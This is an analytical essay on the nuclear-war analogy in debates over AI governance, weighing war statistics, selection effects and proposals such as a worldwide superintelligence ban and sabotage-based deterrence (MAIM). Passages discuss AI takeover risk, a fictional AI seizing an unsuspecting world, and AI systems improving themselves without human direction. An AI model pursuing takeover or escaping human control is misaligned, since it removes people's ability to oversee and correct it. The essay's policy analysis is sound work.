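Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of them came after 1913. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

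That looks like a big improvement. To test whether chance could explain it, Clauset kept the starting dates of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. He did this thousands of times, producing imaginary histories in which nothing ever made war more or less deadly. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

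Long quiet spells are common in such histories because a very few wars cause most of the deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this kind of pattern with the heights of Americans. If heights followed it and the average stayed the same, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking down a line of them would see one tiny person after another and might easily conclude that giants had died out.

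Clauset then calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it stood out from chance by the usual statistical standard. That date would have come only a few decades sooner if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has ruled out that scenario.

His model also implies that a war as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without another was around 60% even if nuclear weapons had changed nothing. By this reckoning, the physicists had lived through an unusually bad stretch, with two world wars in thirty-one years, which helps explain why they were so sure that another was coming soon.

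Other statisticians have found a change in similar data. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used methods designed to detect when a series starts to behave differently. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled battle deaths in wars of all sizes, not just the biggest, and they too picked 1950 as the most likely turning point.

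The decline also looks stronger when researchers divide war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes the size of a war grows automatically with the number of people alive, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Clauset says his test can rule out only a dramatic change, not a smaller one. It would need two centuries to detect that large wars had become half as frequent, so its failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none. He told Nautilus that a richer model, with information about who fought and why, might shorten the wait. None of these studies deals with nuclear war specifically. They mostly show that the long peace does not prove that states have given up fighting.

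People have made that mistake before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was "steadily declining". He cited a peace of nearly forty years, which he called "a circumstance unparalleled" in history, but that peace had ended shortly before he wrote.

### The claim without a date

Campbell Craig, who teaches international politics at Cardiff University, still defends a version of the claim that sets no deadline. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he starts from the facts that several sovereign states have thermonuclear weapons and that no authority can stop them from using them. He thinks this combination "portends an eventual nuclear war", and that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons can solve the problem for good.

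The numbers give him some support. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, which is easily consistent with the record, the chance of one within 200 years is about 63%. Hellman writes in *Rethinking National Security* that even at 1 in 500 a year, a child born today who lives to 80 faces a risk close to that of Russian roulette. Nothing since 1949 shows that these figures are too high.

But Craig moves rather quickly from "possible" to "eventual". He relies on a standard definition of anarchy (the absence of a common world government) as a condition in which major war is possible. An event that is possible every year may still never happen if the annual risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

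If the annual risks of nuclear war add up without limit, war is certain eventually, but it can still be unlikely for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, yet the chance of a million years without nuclear war is about 87%.

Craig considers whether people might come to find nuclear war unthinkable, as they came to reject slavery, and answers that nothing would stop them from changing their minds again. That is fair, but the same is true of a world state. Its member nations would have to keep accepting its authority, and if they stopped, it could break up in a civil war over the weapons it held. On the strict reading, any risk that never disappears will one day destroy humanity, so neither world government nor any other arrangement could ensure survival.

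The useful comparison is between the annual risks of nuclear war under each system. If a world state had a 0.1% annual chance of collapsing into nuclear civil war and the present system has a 0.5% annual chance of producing a nuclear war, the world state would cut the chance of nuclear war over 200 years from 63% to 18%. That would be an excellent reason to want a world state, but it would not make one necessary for survival, and the comparison leaves out the danger of getting there. Craig admits that a transformation on this scale might make war more likely, since the present order is stable partly because its main powers have the bomb.

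### Would anyone be left to notice?

Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no one alive, so the record that survivors see is biased. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If a thousand planets had nuclear weapons and most of those planets destroyed themselves completely, everyone left to estimate the risk would live on one of the surviving planets and see an unbroken peace.

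*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people therefore systematically underestimate how often events of this kind occur. One of its examples is giant volcanic eruptions. If each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and humanity survives one eruption in ten, then out of 100 periods, 50 pass quietly, 5 have an eruption that people survive, and 45 end in extinction. Survivors can look back only on the 55 periods that didn't end in extinction, so they find an eruption in 5 of 55, or one in eleven, when the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

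Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion drawn from it. Survivors know how many eruptions there were, and they also know that they are still alive, which is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a good guide if the record is long enough.

For example, survivors might look back on eleven periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether eruptions happen in one period in two or one in eleven. Among people who have survived that long, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But the chance of surviving that long was 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

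Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the earth from a safe distance. She would have seen humanity die out if it had, so her evidence isn't limited to histories in which humanity survived. After many periods without an eruption, she would conclude that eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts has no reason to disagree with her.

The dispute is not fully settled. Fatal eruptions change how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about how to reason from the mere fact of being one of those people. Thomas expects that part of the argument to be controversial.

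Who is right matters less for nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave many witnesses. Einstein expected a third of humanity to survive one. Suppose he was right and that, as a believer in the effect might say, people should discount a peaceful record in proportion to the missing witnesses. Someone who began undecided between an annual risk of 5% and one of 0.5% would then give the 5% figure a probability of about 6%, instead of 3% without the discount. The effect becomes large only if nuclear war kills nearly everyone.

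The selection effect cannot rescue Russell's forecast. When people argued about the forecast online in 2023, one of them raised the effect in his defense, and another pointed out that two of his three outcomes leave survivors. If his list had been complete, everyone alive after 2000 would be living either in barbarism or under a world government, and we are not. Russell had said that the world could not avoid all three outcomes. The selection effect could still mean that avoiding them was less likely than it looks in hindsight.

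### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

Perhaps the physicists' claim was right when they made it, and people's response to the warning made it wrong. Schubert thinks forecasters often underestimate how much societies will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming, and he calls this "sleepwalk bias". *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on his idea, uses the example of climate change. If scientists frighten governments into cutting emissions, the worst forecasts will fail because people believed them.

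This is a reasonable defence of a plain forecast of disaster, such as Einstein's statement in 1945 that war was sure to come. It does not work for the claim about world government, which was conditional and said that humanity would not survive without one. Warnings could have made that claim irrelevant only by producing a world government. If the warnings instead frightened leaders into banning tests and leaving the bomb unused, and this kept the peace, then they did a great deal of good, but the claim was false.

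The essay recommends making one prediction for what happens if nobody acts and another for what happens if people act as they probably will. The physicists made the first prediction, but most of them considered only one action that could change the result.

A reader of the essay makes a point that weakens self-defeat as an excuse. If the true risk is 60% minus half the announced risk, a forecaster who announces 60% will be wrong, because the public reaction lowers the risk to 30%. But a forecaster who announces 40% will be right, because the reaction lowers it to 40%. As long as the reaction is gradual, there is always some forecast that remains accurate after it is announced. Forecasters who want to be accurate can look for that number, while those trying to frighten people will choose a higher one.

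The evidence that the warnings changed policy is patchy. The earliest warning, the Franck Report, failed completely. It said that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, a passage Russell quoted in 1961. The US government dropped the bomb anyway, and the arms race began.

The campaign of 1945 had more influence on government. Craig describes scientists, intellectuals and a few senior officials pressing for an agency to take over atomic weapons, and Truman agreeing late that year to commission the study that became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. But Truman and his advisers then decided that they could not risk Soviet cheating, and in effect shelved the idea.

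The American political theorist Daniel Deudney, who sympathises with the one-world thinkers, gives them more credit for the longer run in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024). He believes that their ideas had "some real and significant influence", and he treats arms control as a milder part of the same programme, since both try to make nuclear war slower to start. On this view, the bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed would count as partial successes for that programme. But this is a broad judgement about a long period, and those agreements had other causes, including fallout, cost and the Cuban missile crisis.

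Public horror at the bomb mattered in Washington by 1953, when Dulles complained of a taboo and wanted to end it. It is impossible to say how much of that horror came from the physicists and how much from Hiroshima.

Fear of the bomb probably helped to prevent nuclear war, but the evidence that the demand for world government helped is much weaker. The clearest case of a warning that changed the danger it described is Wohlstetter's 1958 article on vulnerable bombers, and he was not asking for world government. The US government acted on much of the article within a few years. Wohlstetter had proposed a remedy that one country could carry out alone, while the federalists needed Moscow to agree.

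### The six premises

The physicists' argument needed all six of its premises, and the record treats them very differently.

1. The American monopoly would not last. This was right. As Russell noted, the Soviet Union took almost exactly four years after Hiroshima, and Franck's group had predicted three or four.

2. No defence or preparation could protect a country. Nobody has built a defence that could stop a large missile attack, so the physicists were right about defence. They were wrong about preparation, because a country can protect enough of its own weapons to deter an attack.

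3. Armed sovereign states sooner or later fight. States have continued to fight, and nuclear powers have fought each other in a small way, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. No two nuclear powers have fought a great war. The premise therefore remains open in the form the argument needed, and Clauset's results are a reason not to declare it dead.

4. In a great war, states will use the bomb. Nobody knows, because there has been no great war since 1945. The restraint of nuclear powers in smaller wars does not settle it, because Russell's argument was about a war in which a state's existence was at stake, and no nuclear power has been in that position with an enemy at its capital.

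5. Such a war would destroy civilisation. This was probably wrong when the Emergency Committee said it in 1946, since the American stockpile was still tiny and nobody else had a bomb. It became much more believable once the superpowers had tens of thousands of far more powerful weapons, so here the physicists were early.

6. Only an authority above states can end war between them. If this means that nothing else could prevent a nuclear war for a long lifetime, it is false, and the claim that humanity could not survive that long without world government falls with it. If it means that nothing else can end war for good, nobody has shown it to be true or false. No other arrangement has ended war, and no world government has ever existed to show that it could.

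## How is the nuclear case used in disputes over what surviving advanced AI requires?

Several well-known people now say that humanity cannot survive advanced AI without a worldwide ban or some other form of global control. Both they and their critics cite what happened after Hiroshima. Sceptics treat the physicists' warnings as a failed prediction. Campaigners for a halt treat the nuclear peace as proof that effort can avert disaster, or the Baruch Plan as a chance that governments threw away. AI governance researchers search nuclear history for treaties and agencies to copy or avoid.

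People who cite the nuclear case are usually arguing about an AI success list, a list of what humanity supposedly needs to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. As in the 1940s, much depends on whether an author writes "must", "only" or "likely".

### Lists that require a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI since 2001, and Nate Soares is its president. The strictest list is theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their case for a worldwide ban runs roughly like this:

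1. Companies grow AI systems by training them, and nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend.
2. A superintelligence with other goals would win any conflict with humanity, so nobody gets a second try.
3. Companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, and the top rung kills everyone, but nobody knows which rung that is. No company or country will stop while its rivals keep climbing.
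4. It makes no difference who builds the thing, or where.

They conclude that a ban must cover every country. Governments would move all the computing power that could train stronger systems to places where several treaty powers could monitor it. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient training methods. If a country went ahead with a forbidden data centre, the others would destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if that country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

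Yudkowsky and Soares state the danger more firmly than the remedy. They write that everyone "will die" if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, and that reckless AI development "must become illegal" everywhere. But they say humanity only "probably cannot survive" if publishing the research stays legal, and they answer "Maybe" when they ask whether it could survive a looser limit on computer chips. Twice they write that "we don't know how else humanity could survive". Russell wrote nearly the same thing at the end of the 1960s, saying he found it difficult to see any other way. Both statements are much weaker than the claim that no other way exists, because they describe only what the writers could think of.

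They set no date. If even one superintelligence built by present methods left people alive, their main prediction would be false. Their claim about the ban is harder to test, because if no one ever builds a superintelligence, no one will learn whether humanity could have survived without the ban.

The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which covers mechanisms that its drafters "think would be required". According to its notes, a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". In the preamble, governments affirm "the necessity of urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action" to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence. They say only that the treaty's own measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction", so a government could sign it while thinking that a different international arrangement would also work.

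MIRI published another version in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By 2025, about thirty models had been trained with over ten times as many. Owners of more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025.

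The two drafts take opposite sides on the veto, which Baruch fought over. In the website's version, a council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, decides by majority with no veto. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent, so either could block a finding against itself. The later version also allows countries to act directly against a violator, which Acheson and Lippmann had said great powers would do anyway.

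Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that their plan would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though they admit that the political will does not exist. Even if the plan is sufficient, it may not be necessary, because a different plan might also work.

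The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that finds it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody.

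Bostrom illustrates this with two alternative nuclear histories. In one, anybody could set off an atomic explosion by passing a current through metal held between two sheets of glass, so preserving cities would require watching nearly everyone. In the other, nobody could protect a retaliatory force, so the side that struck first would win, as Franck's group had feared. The actual bomb needed rare materials and large factories, and countries could hide their missiles at sea. So for Bostrom, the peace since 1945 may show only that the bomb was not a black ball. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. It has no deadline, so eighty peaceful years cannot refute it, and the word "sufficiently" leaves room for arrangements well short of a world government.

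### Lists that manage without one

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, published "The Checklist" in 2024. It sets out what he thinks Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, "will need to accomplish" for superhuman AI to go well. His list requires the company to keep up with the best AI systems, make the first human-level ones safe enough to use, and then have them do much of the remaining safety research, but it does not include a worldwide halt.

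Bowman's list has a company staying at the frontier because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. The company's plan needs this to work, but humanity might survive without that company. MIRI wants nobody at the frontier, so the two lists would contradict each other if both were read as necessary conditions for humanity's survival.

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems goals and behaviour that people can live with. He names three things a civilisation can get better at: making AI safe, measuring how dangerous it is, and holding back its development when necessary for safety. The intermediate goals he considers include a global pause and safely automating alignment research. On this scheme, the better a world is at safety work, the less restraint it needs.

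Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sorted plans by how much political will there is to carry them out. His 2025 essay runs from Plan A, a strong international agreement that provides about ten extra years, to Plan D, in which a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that mostly ignores them. He guessed that the risk of an AI takeover was about 7% under Plan A and about 45% under Plan D. If those guesses are right, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove about five-sixths of the risk, which is a very strong reason to want an agreement. But an agreement would not be a necessary condition for survival, because the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D would still be about 55%.

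Some critics of the strict lists also doubt that such drastic measures are necessary. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If alignment proves fairly easy, milder measures may be enough.

An earlier draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, uses "only" in another sense. It would have states affirm that the creation of superintelligence "should only occur once" the international community is confident of controlling it. This is a rule about when to go ahead, and someone could support it without predicting what will happen if governments ignore it.

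| List | Its wording | What it asks for | Is global control indispensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | "must"; "probably cannot survive" | A ban that covers every country | Yes, as far as they can see |
| MIRI | "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" | An American–Chinese agreement that others join | Nearly |
| Bostrom | "extremely likely, unless" | Much stronger policing or global governance, depending on the technology | Yes, if the hypothesis is true and the technology is of the wrong kind |
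| *Global Compute Cap* | "should only occur once" | Confidence in control before anyone builds | As a rule, not a forecast |
| Bowman | "will need to accomplish" | Technical and organisational work by a leading developer | No |
| Carlsmith | Restraint when safety demands it | Safety research, measurement and restraint | It depends on the other two |
| Greenblatt | Percentages | The best plan that the available will allows | No, but very valuable |

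### What governments were asking for in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

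The prime minister's "must" applies to human control, not to the compact. Most people would count keeping control as part of AI going well, so saying that humanity must keep control is close to saying that it must succeed. The statement leaves open whether keeping control requires an international agreement, and none of the compact's four subjects is a halt. Xi Jinping's call in October 2023 to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which Yudkowsky and Soares quote as a hopeful though weak signal, has the same form.

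The US government asked for less. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had voluntarily promised it that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Later events bear on one of Kraus's objections. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, takes over a world that has no meaningful AI regulation and doesn't suspect anything. Kraus found this inattention implausible. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then governments were paying attention, though none had agreed to anything like the treaty in the book.

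### A prophecy that failed

Sceptics usually argue from the record of earlier alarms. UnHerd offered Russell's failed forecast as possible evidence that "Intellectuals aren't as clever as they think they are". Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) discusses H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs prove so terrible that humanity has to form a utopian world government. Alexander considers Wells's forecast of the weapon pretty good but dismisses the rest with "Sorry, Wells. It was a nice thought."

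Wells and the physicists were right about the technology but wrong about the politics, which suggests doubting the political steps of an argument more than the technical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence is technical. The nuclear case gives no reason to doubt it, though the physicists had a working bomb to reason from and nobody has yet had a superintelligence to examine. Their claim that nothing short of a worldwide ban could save humanity depends on what governments, companies and researchers will manage to do, which is the kind of thing experts on the bomb were bad at predicting.

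The newsletter Pessimists Archive compared warnings about AI to a different failed prediction, about overpopulation. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The newsletter's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* set this beside a prediction by Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come".

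Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have expected this comparison. They write that fear of nuclear war was not a panic, and that the people who felt it were not the ones who predicted overpopulation and famine. This isn't quite true of Russell, who listed both a single world government and a low birth rate everywhere among the conditions for a stable scientific society in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952). But it hardly matters whether the same people held both fears. Ehrlich was wrong about how much food farmers could grow, and his mistake is no evidence about whether a computer program will obey its makers.

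### A disaster that people averted

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the sceptics that people who thought nuclear war would destroy everything within decades "ended up wrong". They think those people understood the danger but misjudged "humanity's ability to decide not to die". They guess that leaders held back because, for the first time in history, everyone with the power to start a war expected to suffer personally if one broke out. They also credit decades of negotiation, arms agreements, monitoring and the direct line between Washington and Moscow, and conclude that people who saw where the world was heading "worked hard to change tracks".

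They are partly right, since Wohlstetter's campaign to protect the bombers and the test bans both fit their description very well. But the fear of retaliation arrived unplanned, about ten years before most of the deliberate protections. Chance also helped, as their own example shows. They say that launching the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 required the consent of three officers and that Arkhipov alone refused. Ketov's fuller account includes no vote, and in it a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to step in.

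The history that Yudkowsky and Soares cite also fits poorly with their list of requirements. The people who "changed tracks" after 1945 did it without world government, the one thing Russell had called indispensable, and used substitutes instead. So the nuclear case supports the hope that people can avoid a disaster that experts expect, but not the idea that there is only one way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that superintelligence allows no substitutes, and the one they offer is that a single failure would be final.

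That argument makes the nuclear treaties a weak precedent for theirs, because a ban that must never fail has to work far better than the agreements it copies. The notes to the draft treaty acknowledge that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb in spite of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppose ten countries could each build a superintelligence in secret, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. After twenty years, about two of them would have one. That would be a respectable record for a nuclear treaty, but the chance that none had succeeded would be only about 13%.

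Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that halting AI would take less than 1% of the effort the Allies put into the Second World War, so anyone who calls it impossible must think governments will never care even that much. But the Baruch Plan, proposed only a year after the war, would also have taken little effort. It failed because neither side trusted the other and because inspections would have shown the Americans which Soviet sites to target. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that Truman and Stalin never believed their own countries would certainly be destroyed without a deal. If so, their plan depends more on persuading governments of the danger than on the resources they have.

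### A chance that governments missed

The campaign group ControlAI, by contrast, presents the nuclear case as one in which the world survived but ran a far greater risk than it had to. Its *Cold War to Code War* (2024) lists the Cuban missile crisis, Able Archer and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for an attack in 1995, and then says that there "was an alternative to these close calls", the Baruch Plan.

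The argument is right that survival does not show the path was safe. But it compares what happened, including the near misses, with a plan that was never put into practice. An Atomic Development Authority would have had crises of its own, perhaps over a seized plant or a suspected secret mine, and Goldschmidt doubted that any control scheme would have held in a major war. Able Archer is also a poor example if Miles is right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

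ControlAI says that when a state gives up sovereignty for arms control, the loss is "largely symbolic", and recommends making that loss less embarrassing. But Moscow's loss in 1946 would have been practical. ControlAI's comparison with the missile talks of the 1970s is stronger, because each side could check on the other without letting inspectors in. It suggests starting with shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems, then moving to stricter commitments. MIRI's path to a treaty similarly begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and only later reaches limits on training.

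### What a believer would risk

James Burnham and, for a time, Russell accepted the idea of a terrible war because they were sure that civilisation would otherwise perish. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells that episode as a story about a dangerous new computer technology. A genius advises the leading country to tell its rival to submit to inspection or be destroyed. Others propose setting up a United Nations agency or giving the technology to every major country at once.

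Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares see the same danger in their proposal that countries threaten to bomb data centres. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says the plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that enforcing the ban would put the world on "a permanent wartime footing". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that countries should make the threat as a plain warning, out of fear, and should also offer membership of the treaty on equal terms.

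Suppose, to use invented numbers, that bombing a data centre carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, or 200 million deaths on average. If the data centre would otherwise have a 90% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, bombing it is clearly the lesser evil, and it remains so as long as that chance is above 2.5%. So someone can favour the strike without being certain of doom. But this reasoning holds only if the strike removes the danger for good and nothing gentler would reduce it. Anyone who believes that only a ban can work has already assumed the second, and most critics have not.

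### Forty-three works on the analogy

Researchers who want practical lessons have produced the most careful work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two large databases of academic publications, an archive of preprints and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history or strategy to draw conclusions about AI. Hatz added others from their reference lists and ended with 43. They fall into four groups:

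- **The early years of the bomb.** One study concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance, so a plan that freezes one country's lead in AI is unlikely to look fair to its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that spies got through even the security of the Manhattan Project, and warns developers not to leave safety work until the last moment in the hope of keeping a secret lead.
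- **Strategy between rivals.** Most scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. One model suggests that work on safety can even increase the danger, if it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.
- **International bodies and treaties.** The International Atomic Energy Agency is a favourite model, but most authors who examine it doubt that anyone could copy it directly. Software is harder to watch than uranium, and many therefore prefer to control the chips.
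- **Safety rules at home.** This newer group borrows from the regulation of nuclear power, for example the rule that an operator has to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, shows what fails, and makes radical proposals respectable because serious people once made them. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

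This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault, since it counts as useful whether or not the nuclear policy carries over. The selection rules also favor the analogy, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. A writer who examined the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend would not be among the 43. The review describes well how people use the comparison, but it cannot show how often the lessons are right. None of its four groups is about whether the physicists were right about what survival required, although that claim most resembles the ones on the strict AI lists.

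### Who picked the examples?

One case can refute a claim that something is indispensable, but it is very thin evidence about such claims in general. Suppose someone assumes that any share of "only this can save us" claims could be false, with every share equally likely. After seeing one false claim, they should raise the chance that the next is false from one-half to two-thirds. They would need to see eight false claims and no true ones to reach 90%. Even this assumes that the claims are alike, and Kraus gives a reason to think they are not: nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while today's AI was developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that bombs don't copy or improve themselves.

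It also assumes that nobody chose the example because of how it turned out. A newsletter about old panics will naturally find panics that came to nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares tell their readers about leaded petrol, Chernobyl and the *Titanic*, where people in charge dismissed the danger and others died. Both sets of examples are accurate, but adding more to either would not show how often warnings turn out to be right.

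Many of the examples could not test whether a measure is necessary, even if someone had picked them at random, because only cases in which people went without the measure can show whether they needed it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the international ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, "which worked". It did work, and it is a good reason to think that worldwide bans are possible. But because governments adopted the ban, nobody found out whether something else would have saved the ozone layer.

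## Do the things credited with preventing nuclear war exist for AI?

AI has weak counterparts to most of the things that helped prevent nuclear war, but no counterpart to the most important one, a retaliatory force that survives an attack. Under the best-known proposal for replacing it, governments would threaten a rival's AI project before it succeeds. AI may also offer one protection that nuclear weapons did not, because a government that builds an uncontrollable system endangers itself as well as its enemies.

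### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in a paper titled *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. A country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other country.
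2. If that country lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger.
3. Its rivals' survival is at stake either way, so they will disable the project before it is finished.
4. Governments that expect this will not try for a monopoly.

Rivals would begin with the mildest measures. Spies might first secretly corrupt a training run, then hackers might openly attack the computers, then missiles might hit the data centres. As a last resort, a government would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to build data centres far from cities, tell one another what would provoke an attack, and accept inspections.

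Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) they threaten to strike first, by sabotaging a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will delay dangerous projects for some years, until governments can check on one another more reliably. Their main example of a project worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help.

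Data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence institute RUSI. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power (Fortune, 2026). But Iran was already at war, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that states have usually sabotaged one another in wartime. It adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

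### What the critics found wrong

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line. The deterring side must be able to state that line and detect when the rival crosses it, and it must be both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival's leaders must care about that harm.

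MIRI's main complaint is that the red line is unclear. Companies automate AI research gradually, so a country could keep taking small steps without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI already produces most of the code at the major AI companies. It is hard to say which further step should trigger an attack.

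MIRI also argues that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

The prospect of delay may not deter a government when the prize is enormous. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the loss of its project at minus 10. It will go ahead if it thinks its chance of success is more than one in eleven, so its rivals would have to convince it that sabotage works at least ten times in eleven. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even an imperfect threat helps, because the racing country has to spend money on protection, may choose safer methods, and reveals its intentions if it presses on. This is a fair argument for using sabotage to slow a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts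 this but doubts that sabotage could halt progress permanently. It adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Governments might also misjudge their rivals' progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American equivalents. Anyone counting chips to track progress would have missed it. Governments could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a country buying many chips for an ordinary cloud service is racing for superintelligence.

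In 1983 Soviet commanders could risk believing Petrov because a Soviet retaliatory force would have survived even if he was wrong. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its chance to respond. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He says MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

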